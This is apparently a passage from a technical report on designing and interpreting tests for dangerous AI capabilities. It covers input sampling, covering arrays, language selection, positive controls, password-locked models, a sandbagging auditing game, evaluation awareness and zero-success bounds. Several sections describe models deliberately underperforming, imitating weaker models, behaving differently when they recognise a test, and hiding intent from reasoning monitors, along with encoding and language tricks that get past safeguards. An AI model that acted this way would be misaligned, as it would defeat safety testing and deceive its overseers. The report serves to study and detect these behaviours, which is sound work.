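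The hundred prompts are not independent attempts. If the expert splits the task wrongly at the start, everything that follows may fail for that reason. In many of the prompts, the expert may be asking for a definition or correcting an earlier step, so those prompts are not attempts at the task.

Suppose the campaign fails, and the tester counts it as a hundred independent failures. A success rate of 3% per prompt would produce that result only about 5% of the time, so the tester reports with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. But if half of all experts would have succeeded with a campaign of this kind, a single campaign had a 50% chance of failing, and the tester's 3% bound would give a false sense of safety.

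Adding experts strengthens the evidence, but by less than you would expect from the number of prompts they try. If ten experts each run one independent campaign and all fail, the results are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 26% per campaign at 95% confidence. Treating their thousand prompts as independent trials would give a limit of about 0.3% per prompt.

Long campaigns are still worth running because the extra prompts give the expert more chances to correct mistakes, so each trial better tests what a determined user could do. Testers should report the number of campaigns and their length, since a thousand single prompts support different claims from ten campaigns of a hundred prompts each.

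The same rule applies to automated testing. One of McFadyen and colleagues' runs could contain hundreds of submissions but was still one run, and a program that rewrites its prompt after every refusal also runs a single campaign. METR accounts for this structure when it calculates the uncertainty of its time horizons, by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks within each group, then whole attempts.

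Starting a new conversation does not always give a fully independent trial. An expert who starts again brings the same knowledge and often the same ideas, so ten campaigns by one person provide less evidence about other experts than one campaign by each of ten people. Similarly, Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeating the same tasks gives a more precise success rate for those tasks but does not reduce the uncertainty about tasks nobody tried.

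The unit of measurement must also match the claim. In the earlier cyberattack example, the non-expert had 200 attempts over four weeks. If an attempt means a fresh campaign, testers must estimate how often whole campaigns succeed. A success rate of 1 in 4,000 per message would be far less reassuring than the same rate per campaign, because a campaign may contain hundreds of messages.

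## Choosing which inputs to test on a limited budget

Users can combine languages, phrasings, encodings, modalities and types of conversation, and any of these can change whether a model succeeds. Suppose a tester wants to cover ten languages, five phrasings, four encodings (plain writing, Base64, a letter cipher and program code), three modalities (typed text, images and speech) and three types of conversation (a single question, a short exchange and a long one). That makes 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,800 combinations for one task.

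A tester with 2,000 trials could try each combination once, but a single trial has a 90% chance of missing an ability that works 10% of the time. Each added feature also multiplies the number of combinations. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) notes that eight features with five possible values each make over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to run at five seconds per test. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and their choice limits what they can claim afterwards.

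### Expected use, equal shares and likely attackers

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of testing. In debug testing, testers favour difficult or suspicious cases to find failures that developers can fix. In acceptance testing, they estimate how often failures will happen in use, so they draw each kind of input about as often as users would enter it.

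Sampling in proportion to expected use supports a claim about ordinary users, but it can miss a rare kind of input almost completely. If one request in 1,000 is in Telugu, a sample of 2,000 will contain about two Telugu trials. Even if the model succeeds at the dangerous task in 10% of Telugu attempts, there is an 81% chance that both trials will fail. The estimate for ordinary use will still be nearly right, because Telugu adds only 0.01 percentage points to the overall success rate, but an attacker can make every request in Telugu and succeed in about 10% of them.

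Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults were of a kind that caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing such faults hardly improves reliability for ordinary users. But an attacker who learns what triggers one can use it the same day, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence about misuse. Testers also have to estimate expected use from limited records. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) carries that uncertainty into the final claim, so having few records makes the claim less precise.

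Giving each channel an equal number of trials supports a separate claim about each one. With 200 trials per language, the tester has a 98% chance of seeing at least one success in a language where the model succeeds 2% of the time. *ASTRAL* (2025) takes this approach to topics, writing styles and persuasion techniques, and suggests adding languages. But a language the model can barely read then gets as many trials as English. Equal numbers per language can also hide untested combinations of language and input format, for instance if all the Telugu trials use typed text.

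Testers who sample each language equally can still estimate the success rate in ordinary use by weighting each language's result by its share of use. Zhao notes that the same correction works for tests that deliberately favour likely failures, under stated assumptions about the sampling.

Instead of splitting trials equally among groups, statisticians often get better estimates with Neyman allocation, which gives more trials to groups that are large or have variable results. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), an equal split reduced the error of an estimated average by about 9% compared with simple random sampling, while an approximate Neyman allocation reduced it by about 16%.

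This method is less useful for supporting a claim that a capability is absent. Jo and Wilson propose running a small pilot to measure the variation, then using the result to divide the remaining trials among the groups. If the pilot produces no successes, the measured variation is zero in every group and the formula gives no answer. A single lucky success can also mislead the tester, because a small first sample may make one group look far more variable than it is (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). Giving every group a fixed minimum number of trials, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), protects against both problems.

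Testers who weight by threat run most trials in the channels that likely attackers would use, such as the languages they speak and the tools they can afford. The results support a claim about those attackers, but not about anyone the threat analysis overlooked. Attackers who learn which channels were tested most may also deliberately use others.

### Following partial successes

Adaptive search uses early results to decide what to try next. In Sorokin and colleagues' method, a program starts with 20 random combinations of features, such as a topic, a level of politeness and a kind of misspelling. One language model writes a prompt for each combination, and another scores the tested model's answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The program keeps the combinations that produced the least safe answers, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and repeats. For a dangerous capability,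 the score could be the number of steps the model completes in a simulated attack.

Across the experiments, this search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as other methods, but random testing found a wider range of failures in four of the six models tested with malicious prompts. The search did slightly better than random testing on GPT-5-Chat, the model in which failures were hardest to find. The malicious prompts tested safeguards, so the results don't show how well the search would find a hidden capability.

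Adaptive search is good at showing that a capability is present, but its failures are harder to interpret because a whole search counts as only one campaign. A failed search supports a claim about attackers who search in a similar way with similar effort. Adaptive search also needs partial successes to guide it, so if every attempt at the dangerous task scores zero, it is no better than random testing.

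### Covering every pair

Software testers often use covering arrays, which are lists of tests that include every pair of settings at least once. Four tests are enough for two languages, two encodings and two modalities:

| Test | Language | Encoding | Modality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Plain | Text |
| 2 | English | Base64 | Image |
| 3 | Hindi | Plain | Image |
| 4 | Hindi | Base64 | Text |

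Hindi appears with both encodings and both modalities, and Base64 appears with both languages and both modalities. But the list includes only four of the eight possible combinations, so these tests will miss a capability that the model shows only when given Hindi encoded in Base64 in an image.

In the larger example, ten languages and five phrasings make 50 pairs, and each test can include only one pair, so the array needs at least 50 tests. Fifty are enough, because Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* lists a 50-row array with one column of ten settings and ten columns of five. The tester can assign languages to the ten-setting column, and phrasings, encodings, modalities and conversation types to one five-setting column each, listing some settings twice where there are fewer than five.

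The case for covering arrays comes from conventional software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency, one or two factors cause most software failures, and nearly all failures involve at most six. Several studies found that covering all combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing found. In the larger example, covering every combination of three factors takes at least 200 tests, and covering every combination of four takes at least 600. NIST recommends keeping the number of settings below about ten per factor. A tester with 100 languages and five phrasings would need at least 500 tests just to cover every language-phrasing pair.

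Some combinations make no sense, such as reading Base64 aloud, so *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines a test suite as containing only valid combinations. Testers should exclude invalid combinations before they generate the array, because deleting tests afterwards would also remove the other pairs that appear in them.

A 50-test array includes each pair of language and phrasing only once, so it will probably miss an ability that appears in only 10% of tests with a particular pair. The tester can run more arrays, preferably different ones, so that the same pair appears with other encodings and modalities. As the number of tests grows, arrays lose much of their advantage over random sampling. Fifty random combinations will leave out any given pair of language and phrasing 36% of the time, but 500 will almost never leave it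 out.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how much covering arrays help with AI models. They gave four small models questions about images, with five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five to the text, such as typing errors. Each kind of change had four strengths, which made 400 combinations of an image change with a text change. Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on 26 to 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under each change alone. Yet fewer than 0.6% of the answers under combined changes were wrong, so an average would have hidden most of the problem.

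The table gives the percentage of these affected questions that each method found within 25 combinations.

| How the tester chose combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than starting with the strongest changes. Testing first where other models had failed worked best. The percentages may not apply to testing for dangerous capabilities, because Wan and Wang looked for right answers that became wrong, while a capability tester looks for failures that become successes. Still, the results suggest keeping detailed records of each model's tests and using them to decide what to test first in the next model. Some trials should test other channels, because a new model may succeed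 where earlier ones failed.

Reviewers can also use this idea to check somebody else's tests. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* explains that any set of tests covers some share of the possible pairs or triples, even if its designers never used a covering array. A developer could report that share alongside the number of prompts. *RACC* (2026) applies a similar measure inside the model, counting the pairs of safety-related concepts that a set of prompts activates together.

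### Which languages to include

All these methods start from a list of languages, which the tester also has to choose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief published in July by an industry body of AI developers, suggests dividing languages into three tiers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

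- The top tier gets full evaluation. Developers choose these languages by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
- The middle tier gets basic evaluation.
- Languages with little data get a minimum level of safety testing and targeted research.

The brief doesn't specify how many languages belong in each tier or how many trials they need. Even the basic tier would be an improvement for many languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) found almost no safety tests for languages with little data.

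The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to include more languages when testing for jailbreaks and other adversarial use than when testing for ordinary use. If few people use a model in some language, a fault there affects few ordinary users. But an attacker can choose that language because the model's safeguards are weak in it, and doesn't need to speak it if a translation program is good enough.

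That argument is strongest for safeguards. Once testers have removed the safeguards, testing in a language the model reads badly is less likely to reveal a capability that testing in English misses. Exceptions include the unlearning that failed in other languages and technical knowledge written mainly in languages other than English. For a claim of absence, it therefore makes sense to put the languages of the relevant technical literature in the top tier, even if they have few speakers.

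Each added language requires qualified graders as well as more trials. The Frontier Model Forum wants graders who have both native fluency and expertise in weapons or cybersecurity, and such people are scarce. It also recommends testing combinations of language, cultural context and the user's fluency or expertise, which would add to the factors that produced the original 1,800 combinations.

Some researchers choose languages by how much their grammars differ. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) compared such choices with the 20 languages used most often in earlier studies. XLM-R Large, an older model, averaged 59.7% accuracy on a text classification test in those 20 languages, 10.1% across all 1,506 languages available, and 5.9% in 20 languages chosen to be as different as possible.

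The 20 commonly used languages give a developer a badly misleading picture of how well a model works across the world's languages. But a tester looking for a dangerous capability learns the most from languages in which the model might succeed, and a list chosen only for variety would use most of the budget on languages the model can hardly read.

### How COVER chooses a set

COVER, which Skow and colleagues built to choose a few languages for unlearning that would cover the rest, compares languages by the model's own internal activity. The simplest version works as follows:

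1. Translate a set of harmless questions into every candidate language.
2. Run each question through the model and record the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, in every layer.
3. For two languages, measure how similar the activity is for a question and its translation. Subtract the similarity between that question and the closest *different* question in the second language. The average over all questions is the margin for that pair of languages.
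4. For each possible set of languages, take every language outside the set and find its highest margin with a language inside it. Average these values and choose the set with the highest average.

The subtraction in step 3 matters because a model may respond in a similar way to everything written in two languages. A high margin shows that it represents matching questions as more alike than unrelated ones. If M(s, t) is the margin from language s to language t, the score of a set S is:

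F(S) = the average, over every t outside S, of the highest M(s, t) for any s in S

Suppose the tester must choose two of English, Spanish, Japanese and Korean. English and Spanish have a margin of 0.5, Japanese and Korean have 0.4, and every other pair has 0.2. English and Spanish are the strongest languages individually, with an average margin of 0.30 each, compared with 0.27 each for Japanese and Korean. But together they cover Japanese and Korean only at 0.2, so they score 0.20 as a pair. English and Japanese cover Spanish at 0.5 and Korean at 0.4, so they score 0.45.

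Skow and colleagues found the same problem in practice. For Qwen, English, Spanish and Chinese worked best on their own. In one set of runs, however, that combination was the worst of 20 trios, leaving 55% of the model's access to the facts in the other languages. Arabic, Japanese and Spanish left only 26%, even though Japanese was the weakest language on its own. One likely reason is that a trio that includes Japanese no longer has to cover it as one of the other languages.

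The full version of COVER scores sets on six measures, including the average, minimum and spread of their coverage, and weights them using 180 results from earlier unlearning experiments. Compared with the average over all possible trios, it reduced the remaining access in other languages by 7.8 to 27.3% on new sets of invented facts, but by only 0.9 to 6.1% on real news articles. For one of the three models, reusing the best trio from an earlier unlearning task sometimes worked much better than COVER.

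COVER might also help choose *test* languages, though Skow and colleagues did not examine this use. If a model represents two languages almost identically, its failure in one should be better evidence that it would fail in the other. The tester could then test only one of them and use the saved trials on a language that the other tests don't cover. But the experiments measured whether forgetting spreads between languages, and failure at a dangerous task may not follow the same pattern. Two languages that produce similar internal activity on harmless questions may also not do so on questions about weapons. The method requires access to that activity, which outside testers often lack.

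A developer also shouldn't use the same set of languages for every task. *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024), which studied training rather than testing, found that no single set was best for all tasks. A cautious tester could first choose some languages based on the threat and on where the technical knowledge was published, then use COVER's score only to choose the rest.

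### Dividing 2,000 trials

The example below combines several of these methods for one task, using a version of the model without safeguards. It doesn't include the harmless reading checks, which need their own budget. A long conversation counts as one trial but costs far more than a single question, so including long conversations may reduce the number of trials a fixed budget can cover.

| Part | Trials | How to use them | What they support |
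|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum per language | 600 | 60 per language in plain typed text | A claim about each language |
| Covering arrays | 800 | 16 different arrays of 50 tests | Wide coverage of pairs |
| Likely attacks | 300 | 100 in each of three channels | A claim about named attackers |
| Adaptive search | 200 | Start from the best partial successes | Finding a hidden success |
| Fresh repeats | 100 | Repeat the most promising combinations | A fairer estimate of their success rates |

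The 60 trials in each language consist of four attempts at every pairing of the five phrasings and three conversation types. The 16 arrays test every pair of language and phrasing 16 times, and every pair of language and encoding about 20 times. The tester should run these 1,400 trials first, because the adaptive search starts from their results. The last 100 trials are fresh repeats, which are necessary because a combination that looked best in a large search may have succeeded by chance. If no combination shows even partial success, the tester can use these 100 trials on random untested combinations instead.

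None of the trials are chosen to match expected use, because the claim is about misuse. If the developer also wants an estimate for ordinary users, it can reweight the results from the first two parts. It should leave out the adaptive search, because the inputs in that part depended on earlier answers.

The next table compares this plan with trying all 1,800 combinations once. It shows the chance of at least one success for three hypothetical hidden abilities, counting only the language minimum and the covering arrays.

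| Where the model can do the task | Success rate there | Every combination once | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language, in plain typed text | 5% | 54% | 97% |
| One language, in one cipher | 10% | 99% | 88% |
| One combination, outside plain typed text | 20% | 20% | 9% |

The mixed plan is much better at finding an ability that appears in plain typed text in one language. It is somewhat worse at finding one that appears only in a cipher, but it leaves 600 trials for likely attacks, adaptive search and repeats, while trying every combination once leaves only 200. If the developer has used unlearning, or there is another reason to expect the ability to appear in unusual encodings, the tester should move trials from the language minimum to the arrays. Neither plan is likely to find an ability that exists in only one combination. To have a 95% chance of finding it without knowing where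 to look, the tester would need 14 trials of every combination, or 25,200 in total.

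## Checking that the tests would have found the capability

A plan for 2,000 trials is useful only if the trials would reveal the capability in a model that has it. A wrong file name, overly strict marking or poor prompts can make any model fail. To rule this out, testers can run the same tests on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. This shows how often the whole procedure, including the prompts, tools and marking, finds the capability, while a reading check shows only whether a model can follow requests in a channel.

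### Three kinds of control

The simplest control is a stronger model that has already done the task. If it succeeds again, the task is solvable, the tools work and the marker recognises a correct answer. But a much stronger model may work around a fault that would stop the model under test, or succeed with a prompt that a barely capable model would misread. A control that can only just do the task gives a more cautious estimate of whether the tests would have found the capability.

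Testers can also run the test on a version of the same model without refusal training, to distinguish refusal from inability. But if that version fails too, they can't tell whether the test would have found the capability, because they don't know whether either version has it.

Finally, researchers can deliberately hide the capability in a model that has it, keeping a way to bring it back. Because they know the model has the capability, they can measure how often a test finds it. This is the closest imitation of a capability that ordinary prompts miss, although one hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one hidden by accident.

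### How much a failure should change the estimate

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for using the results from controls. Let q₁ be the rate at which a trial ends in success on models with the capability, and q₀ the rate on models without it. After n independent trials with no success:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The ratio is the probability of the failures if the model has the capability, divided by their probability if it doesn't. Testers multiply their earlier odds that the model has the capability by this ratio, so a smaller ratio is stronger evidence that the model lacks it.

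Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, and each trial is a full campaign by an expert. One failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A tester who began with even odds that the model has the capability should now put the probability at 10%. A second failure lowers it to about 1.2%. Kaur contrasts this with a fixed list of prompts that draws harmful output from an unsafe model once in 1,000 prompts and from an acceptable one once in 2,000. That list would need about 4,400 prompts to give as much evidence as one failed campaign.

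Now suppose q₀ is 0.85. This could happen if the marker accepts plausible but wrong answers, or if the expert running the campaign supplies most of the solution. Each failure then gives a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 2/3, and five failures together give 0.13. Those five failures are weaker evidence than the single failure in the first example, even though q₁ is the same. If q₀ were also 0.9, the ratio would be 1, and no number of failures would be evidence about whether the model has the capability.

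A high success rate on capable models (q₁) is not enough to show that a test is good, because testers also need to know how often it reports the capability in models that lack it (q₀). Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report q₁, and that nobody can weigh a negative result without it. q₀ is harder to estimate. Testers can run the procedure on models that they are confident lack the capability, such as much smaller ones, and use the highest rate compatible with the results. This may understate the strength of the evidence, but that is safer than overstating it.

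### A control is itself a sample

If testers find the capability in ten out of ten trials on a control, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only about 74%, because a test that finds the capability 74% of the time would still find it ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The best estimate of q₁ is 100%, but putting that into the formula gives a ratio of zero, as if a single failure to find the capability in another model proved that it was absent.

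With q₁ at 0.74 and q₀ at 0.1, one failure gives a ratio of 0.29, so the odds fall by a factor of about 3.5. If the testers had missed the capability once in the ten trials, the lower bound would be about 61%. Raising the bound to 90% would take at least 29 trials, even if the testers found the capability in every one.

The same uncertainty applies to q₀. If ten trials on models without the capability produce no successes, q₀ could still be as high as 26%. With both cautious figures, the ratio for a failed trial is 0.26/0.74, or 0.35.

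These bounds also apply only to the control model that the testers used. Repeating the test on one model does not show how well the test works on another, whose ability may be weaker or harder to bring out. Testing several different controls would show more of that variation than testing one control many times.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to build controls with a hidden capability. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They hid the ability to write code, solve maths problems, answer multiple-choice questions and explain mistakes in code, mostly in models with about 7 billion weights. They then tried to recover these abilities without the password.

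Ordinary prompts produced only the weaker performance. In the multiple-choice task, the model gave poor answers even when the prompt included a correctly answered example. But the researchers made no special effort to protect the locks against more skilful prompts, so the study is weak evidence of how well such prompts work.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. In the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice task took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the performance, however many the researchers used.

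The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which they scored the model's own answers instead of providing good ones. This recovered most of the coding skill but did worse in maths, where the locked model produced too few correct solutions to reward. In a toy task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

Later studies found that no one method works best on every hidden capability. Mahran cites a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues in which prompting recovered hidden multiple-choice performance, but only fine-tuning recovered one model's coding ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on two altered versions of a Mistral model, one with a password lock and one that was "circuit-broken", meaning that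 training had disrupted its internal activity on certain topics. The table shows accuracy after each method.

| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning (better of two methods) | 39.2% | 58.4% |
| Adjusting selected internal components | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 0.0% |

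Fine-tuning recovered much less than prompting did from the password-locked model, so fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, which succeeded in 2024, does not work as well on every lock. Worked examples did well on that model but poorly on the circuit-broken one.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such method did as well as fine-tuning across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On another team's models, the method closed 94 to 99% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance for two Mistral models, but only 44% for a Gemma model.

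### Fine-tuning as a check on the choice of channel

Testers who rely on prompts have to find one that brings out the capability. Fine-tuning can change how the model responds to ordinary requests, so it depends less on choosing the right kind of input. Greenblatt and colleagues used it to bring out capabilities locked behind a password without having to guess the password. Training on English answers might also bring out knowledge that a model otherwise reveals only in Russian, though their experiments did not test this.

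Fine-tuning has limits, even for testers with access to the weights. They may have no good demonstrations of a task that no human can yet do, and demonstrations of a dangerous task may be dangerous too. Fine-tuning also doesn't test what the model could do with better tools or a better scaffold. And if the claim covers only what users can do with prompts, an improvement is hard to interpret because it may come from new learning, as with the chemistry textbooks.

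Testers also need a positive control when fine-tuning fails to elicit a dangerous capability. They could take a copy of the model, lock a harmless skill of similar difficulty, and check that the same fine-tuning recovers it. If the fine-tuning doesn't recover the harmless skill, its failure on the dangerous task is weak evidence that the capability is absent.

### An auditing game

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could recognise it. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify those two. Cedar underperformed on many tasks by imitating a weaker model, and Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

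In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right.

Cedar's mistakes looked ordinary. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it gave the correct answer, 11, with its password. Without the password, it reasoned much as a weak model would and answered 8. Yew was an honest model, a small one that its builders had padded to look larger. The testers were nonetheless 95% confident that it was sandbagging, partly because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

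Training on one correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that task. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises during the game. When it was tried afterward, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Oak's password had raised the score by only 13, so the training probably taught Oak something new as well as restoring what it had hidden.

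Some honest models improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because their opponent always made the same moves, so they could copy a winning game. These gains make it hard to tell which models were sandbagging. They matter less when the claim is that a model lacks a capability, because if the model still fails after effective training, that failure supports the claim, whatever the reason for its earlier score.

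Demonstrations of other tasks were less reliable. They raised Cedar's scores on most tasks but did not raise Oak's on the hacking exercises. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations in one subject unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. The results probably differ because all of those subjects were locked, so training on one weakened the locks on the rest, whereas Oak was hiding nothing on the other tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that demonstrations from a subject that was not locked worked poorly. Testers therefore need demonstrations close to the dangerous task.

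Training the models to stop refusing cut refusals almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model performed any better. A version of a model without refusal training may therefore still have a capability that it doesn't show in tests.

Taylor and colleagues caution that models with artificial locks may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for their own reasons. Both sandbagging models also came from the same original model. The practice and main games together included only ten models, which is too few to estimate how often any method works.

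### When the model recognises a test

A model can underperform selectively only if it has a cue for when to do so, and one possible cue is that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. So if a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, testers can't assume that it hasn't noticed.

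A model can recognise a test without that changing the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of testing had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

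Whether awareness of being tested raises or lowers a model's performance may depend on what the model thinks the test measures. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that treats a request as a test of the model's abilities from reasoning that suspects a test of its safety, and finds that the first kind predicts compliance. Awareness could therefore make some models try harder at a dangerous task, while a model hiding the ability would do worse.

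Kaur points out that a q₁ measured on a control overstates how well the test works on such a model. Suppose the test finds the capability in 90% of trials on the control, but the model under test recognises 80% of trials as tests and always fails those. The real rate is then 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. If q₀ is 0.1, a failed trial gives a ratio of 0.82/0.9, or 0.91, which is almost no evidence that the capability is absent. More trials may not help much, because a model that follows one policy whenever it recognises a test will fail all those trials for the same reason.

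### Why exact imitation leaves no trace

Mahran's October 2026 paper, which describes models by the distinctions they can draw, proves that behaviour alone cannot expose an exact imitation of a weaker model. For example, one model might read both the reasoning and the final answer in a worked solution, while a weaker one reads only the final answer. The weaker model must give the same reply to any two solutions with the same final answer. The stronger model also sees the final answer, so it can ignore the reasoning and reply as the weaker one would.

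If the stronger model replies to every input exactly as the weaker one would, no test based on replies can tell the two apart, even with better prompts, harder questions or more expert graders. This argument applies to any pair of models in which the stronger one makes every distinction that the weaker one makes.

The proof assumes that the model has no memory of earlier questions, so each reply depends only on the features it detects in the current input. It treats this detection as exact, although real models distinguish inputs by degrees, and it counts any randomness as part of the input. The proof shows only that a suitable set of replies exists. To produce them, the model must contain information about how the weaker model would behave and be able to compute its replies, and the proof does not show that a real model can do either.

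Without these assumptions, the result is close to a truism, that testers can't distinguish two systems that always behave alike. The practical question is how close an imitation must be to fool testers. Cedar fooled them even though it counted 8 instruments where the weaker model counted 6. Testers can tell an inexact imitation from the weaker model only if they find an input where the replies differ and know what the weaker model would have said. Even then, they learn only that the model is not that particular weaker model, because an honest model might make the same mistakes.

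If a model is imitating a weaker one imperfectly, testing it in more languages and formats gives it more chances to reveal the capability. But a model that fails every test may still be imitating a weaker one well.

### Replies to the argument

Since the proof concerns an unchanged model, testers can respond by changing the model. They can fine-tune it, or they can add random noise to its weights, which may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the skill. Mahran cites a 2025 study by Tice and colleagues in which noise significantly raised the scores of models instructed to underperform, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Noise was much less useful in the auditing game, where the best score with noise was on average 9% above the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% above it on other tasks. That difference was too small to distinguish the two kinds of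 task reliably. Fine-tuning has a better record, but a model could perform well on the training examples and still underperform elsewhere.

Testers can also use evidence that the model doesn't control, such as a system log it cannot edit. Mahran shows that if testers check all their sources against one another, a model that controls one source can hide only differences that the other sources also miss. Measurements of the model's internal activity can be another source if the model cannot shape that activity. In the auditing game, these measurements correctly pointed to deception in Cedar but not in Oak, and the double negatives caused false alarms.

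A model's written reasoning is a weaker check because the model produces it along with the answer. Mahran describes experiments by Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025), who told models to underperform and used another model to monitor their reasoning. The monitor missed 2 to 6% of successful attempts to underperform when the models did not know about it, and 16 to 36% when they did and were trying to hide what they were doing. The monitor still caught most attempts, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

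Any method for catching sandbagging also needs a control group of genuinely weak models. One simple detector flags a model when it fails to draw a distinction the tester can draw. Mahran proves that this detector would flag every genuinely weaker model under exhaustive testing and miss a stronger model posing as the tester's equal. Testers who tried it only on sandbagging models might never notice these errors, because it would sometimes catch less careful sandbaggers and so look useful.

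Developers can also argue separately that a model is unlikely to be hiding its abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats the claim that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" as a distinct part of its case. It lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger, and awareness of testing more common, than Anthropic believes.

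## What a test with no successes shows

When a model never succeeds in a test, its true success rate may still be above zero. Testers can use this negative result to calculate an upper bound, the highest success rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence. The simplest calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they all use the same channel, and that the grader never misses a success. Real tests often break these assumptions, usually in ways that make the calculated bound too low.

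### The exact bound and the rule of three

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it fails every time is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance reaches 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 520 trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were any higher, 520 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Some software reports a two-sided 95% interval instead, which leaves only 2.5% for the upper end and raises the bound to 0.71%.

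The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without complications. They advised using it when there are more than 30 patients. With ten trials, the approximation gives 30% and the exact formula 26%.

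Testers can also use the formula to plan how many trials to run. Excluding a success rate of p requires ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) straight failures, which is 299 for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. Engineers use the same formula to certify products that must not fail, and *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that estimates the age of shop customers. Supporting the earlier cyberattack claim, which set a limit of 1 in 4,000 in every channel, would require about 12,000 straight failures per channel.

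Testers can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.57% only if they start from a prior, which describes how likely they thought each rate was before the test. The bound was calculated without one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice. After 520 failures, for example, one common neutral prior gives an expected rate of 0.19% and another gives 0.10%. They prefer priors that use whatever is already known, and warn that a cautious upper bound may backfire in later calculations. Suppose a second model fails all 100 of its trials, for a bound of 3.0%. A developer that treated the two bounds as estimates would rank the second model as about five times as dangerous, when the only difference is that it had fewer trials.

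### Testing against a threshold

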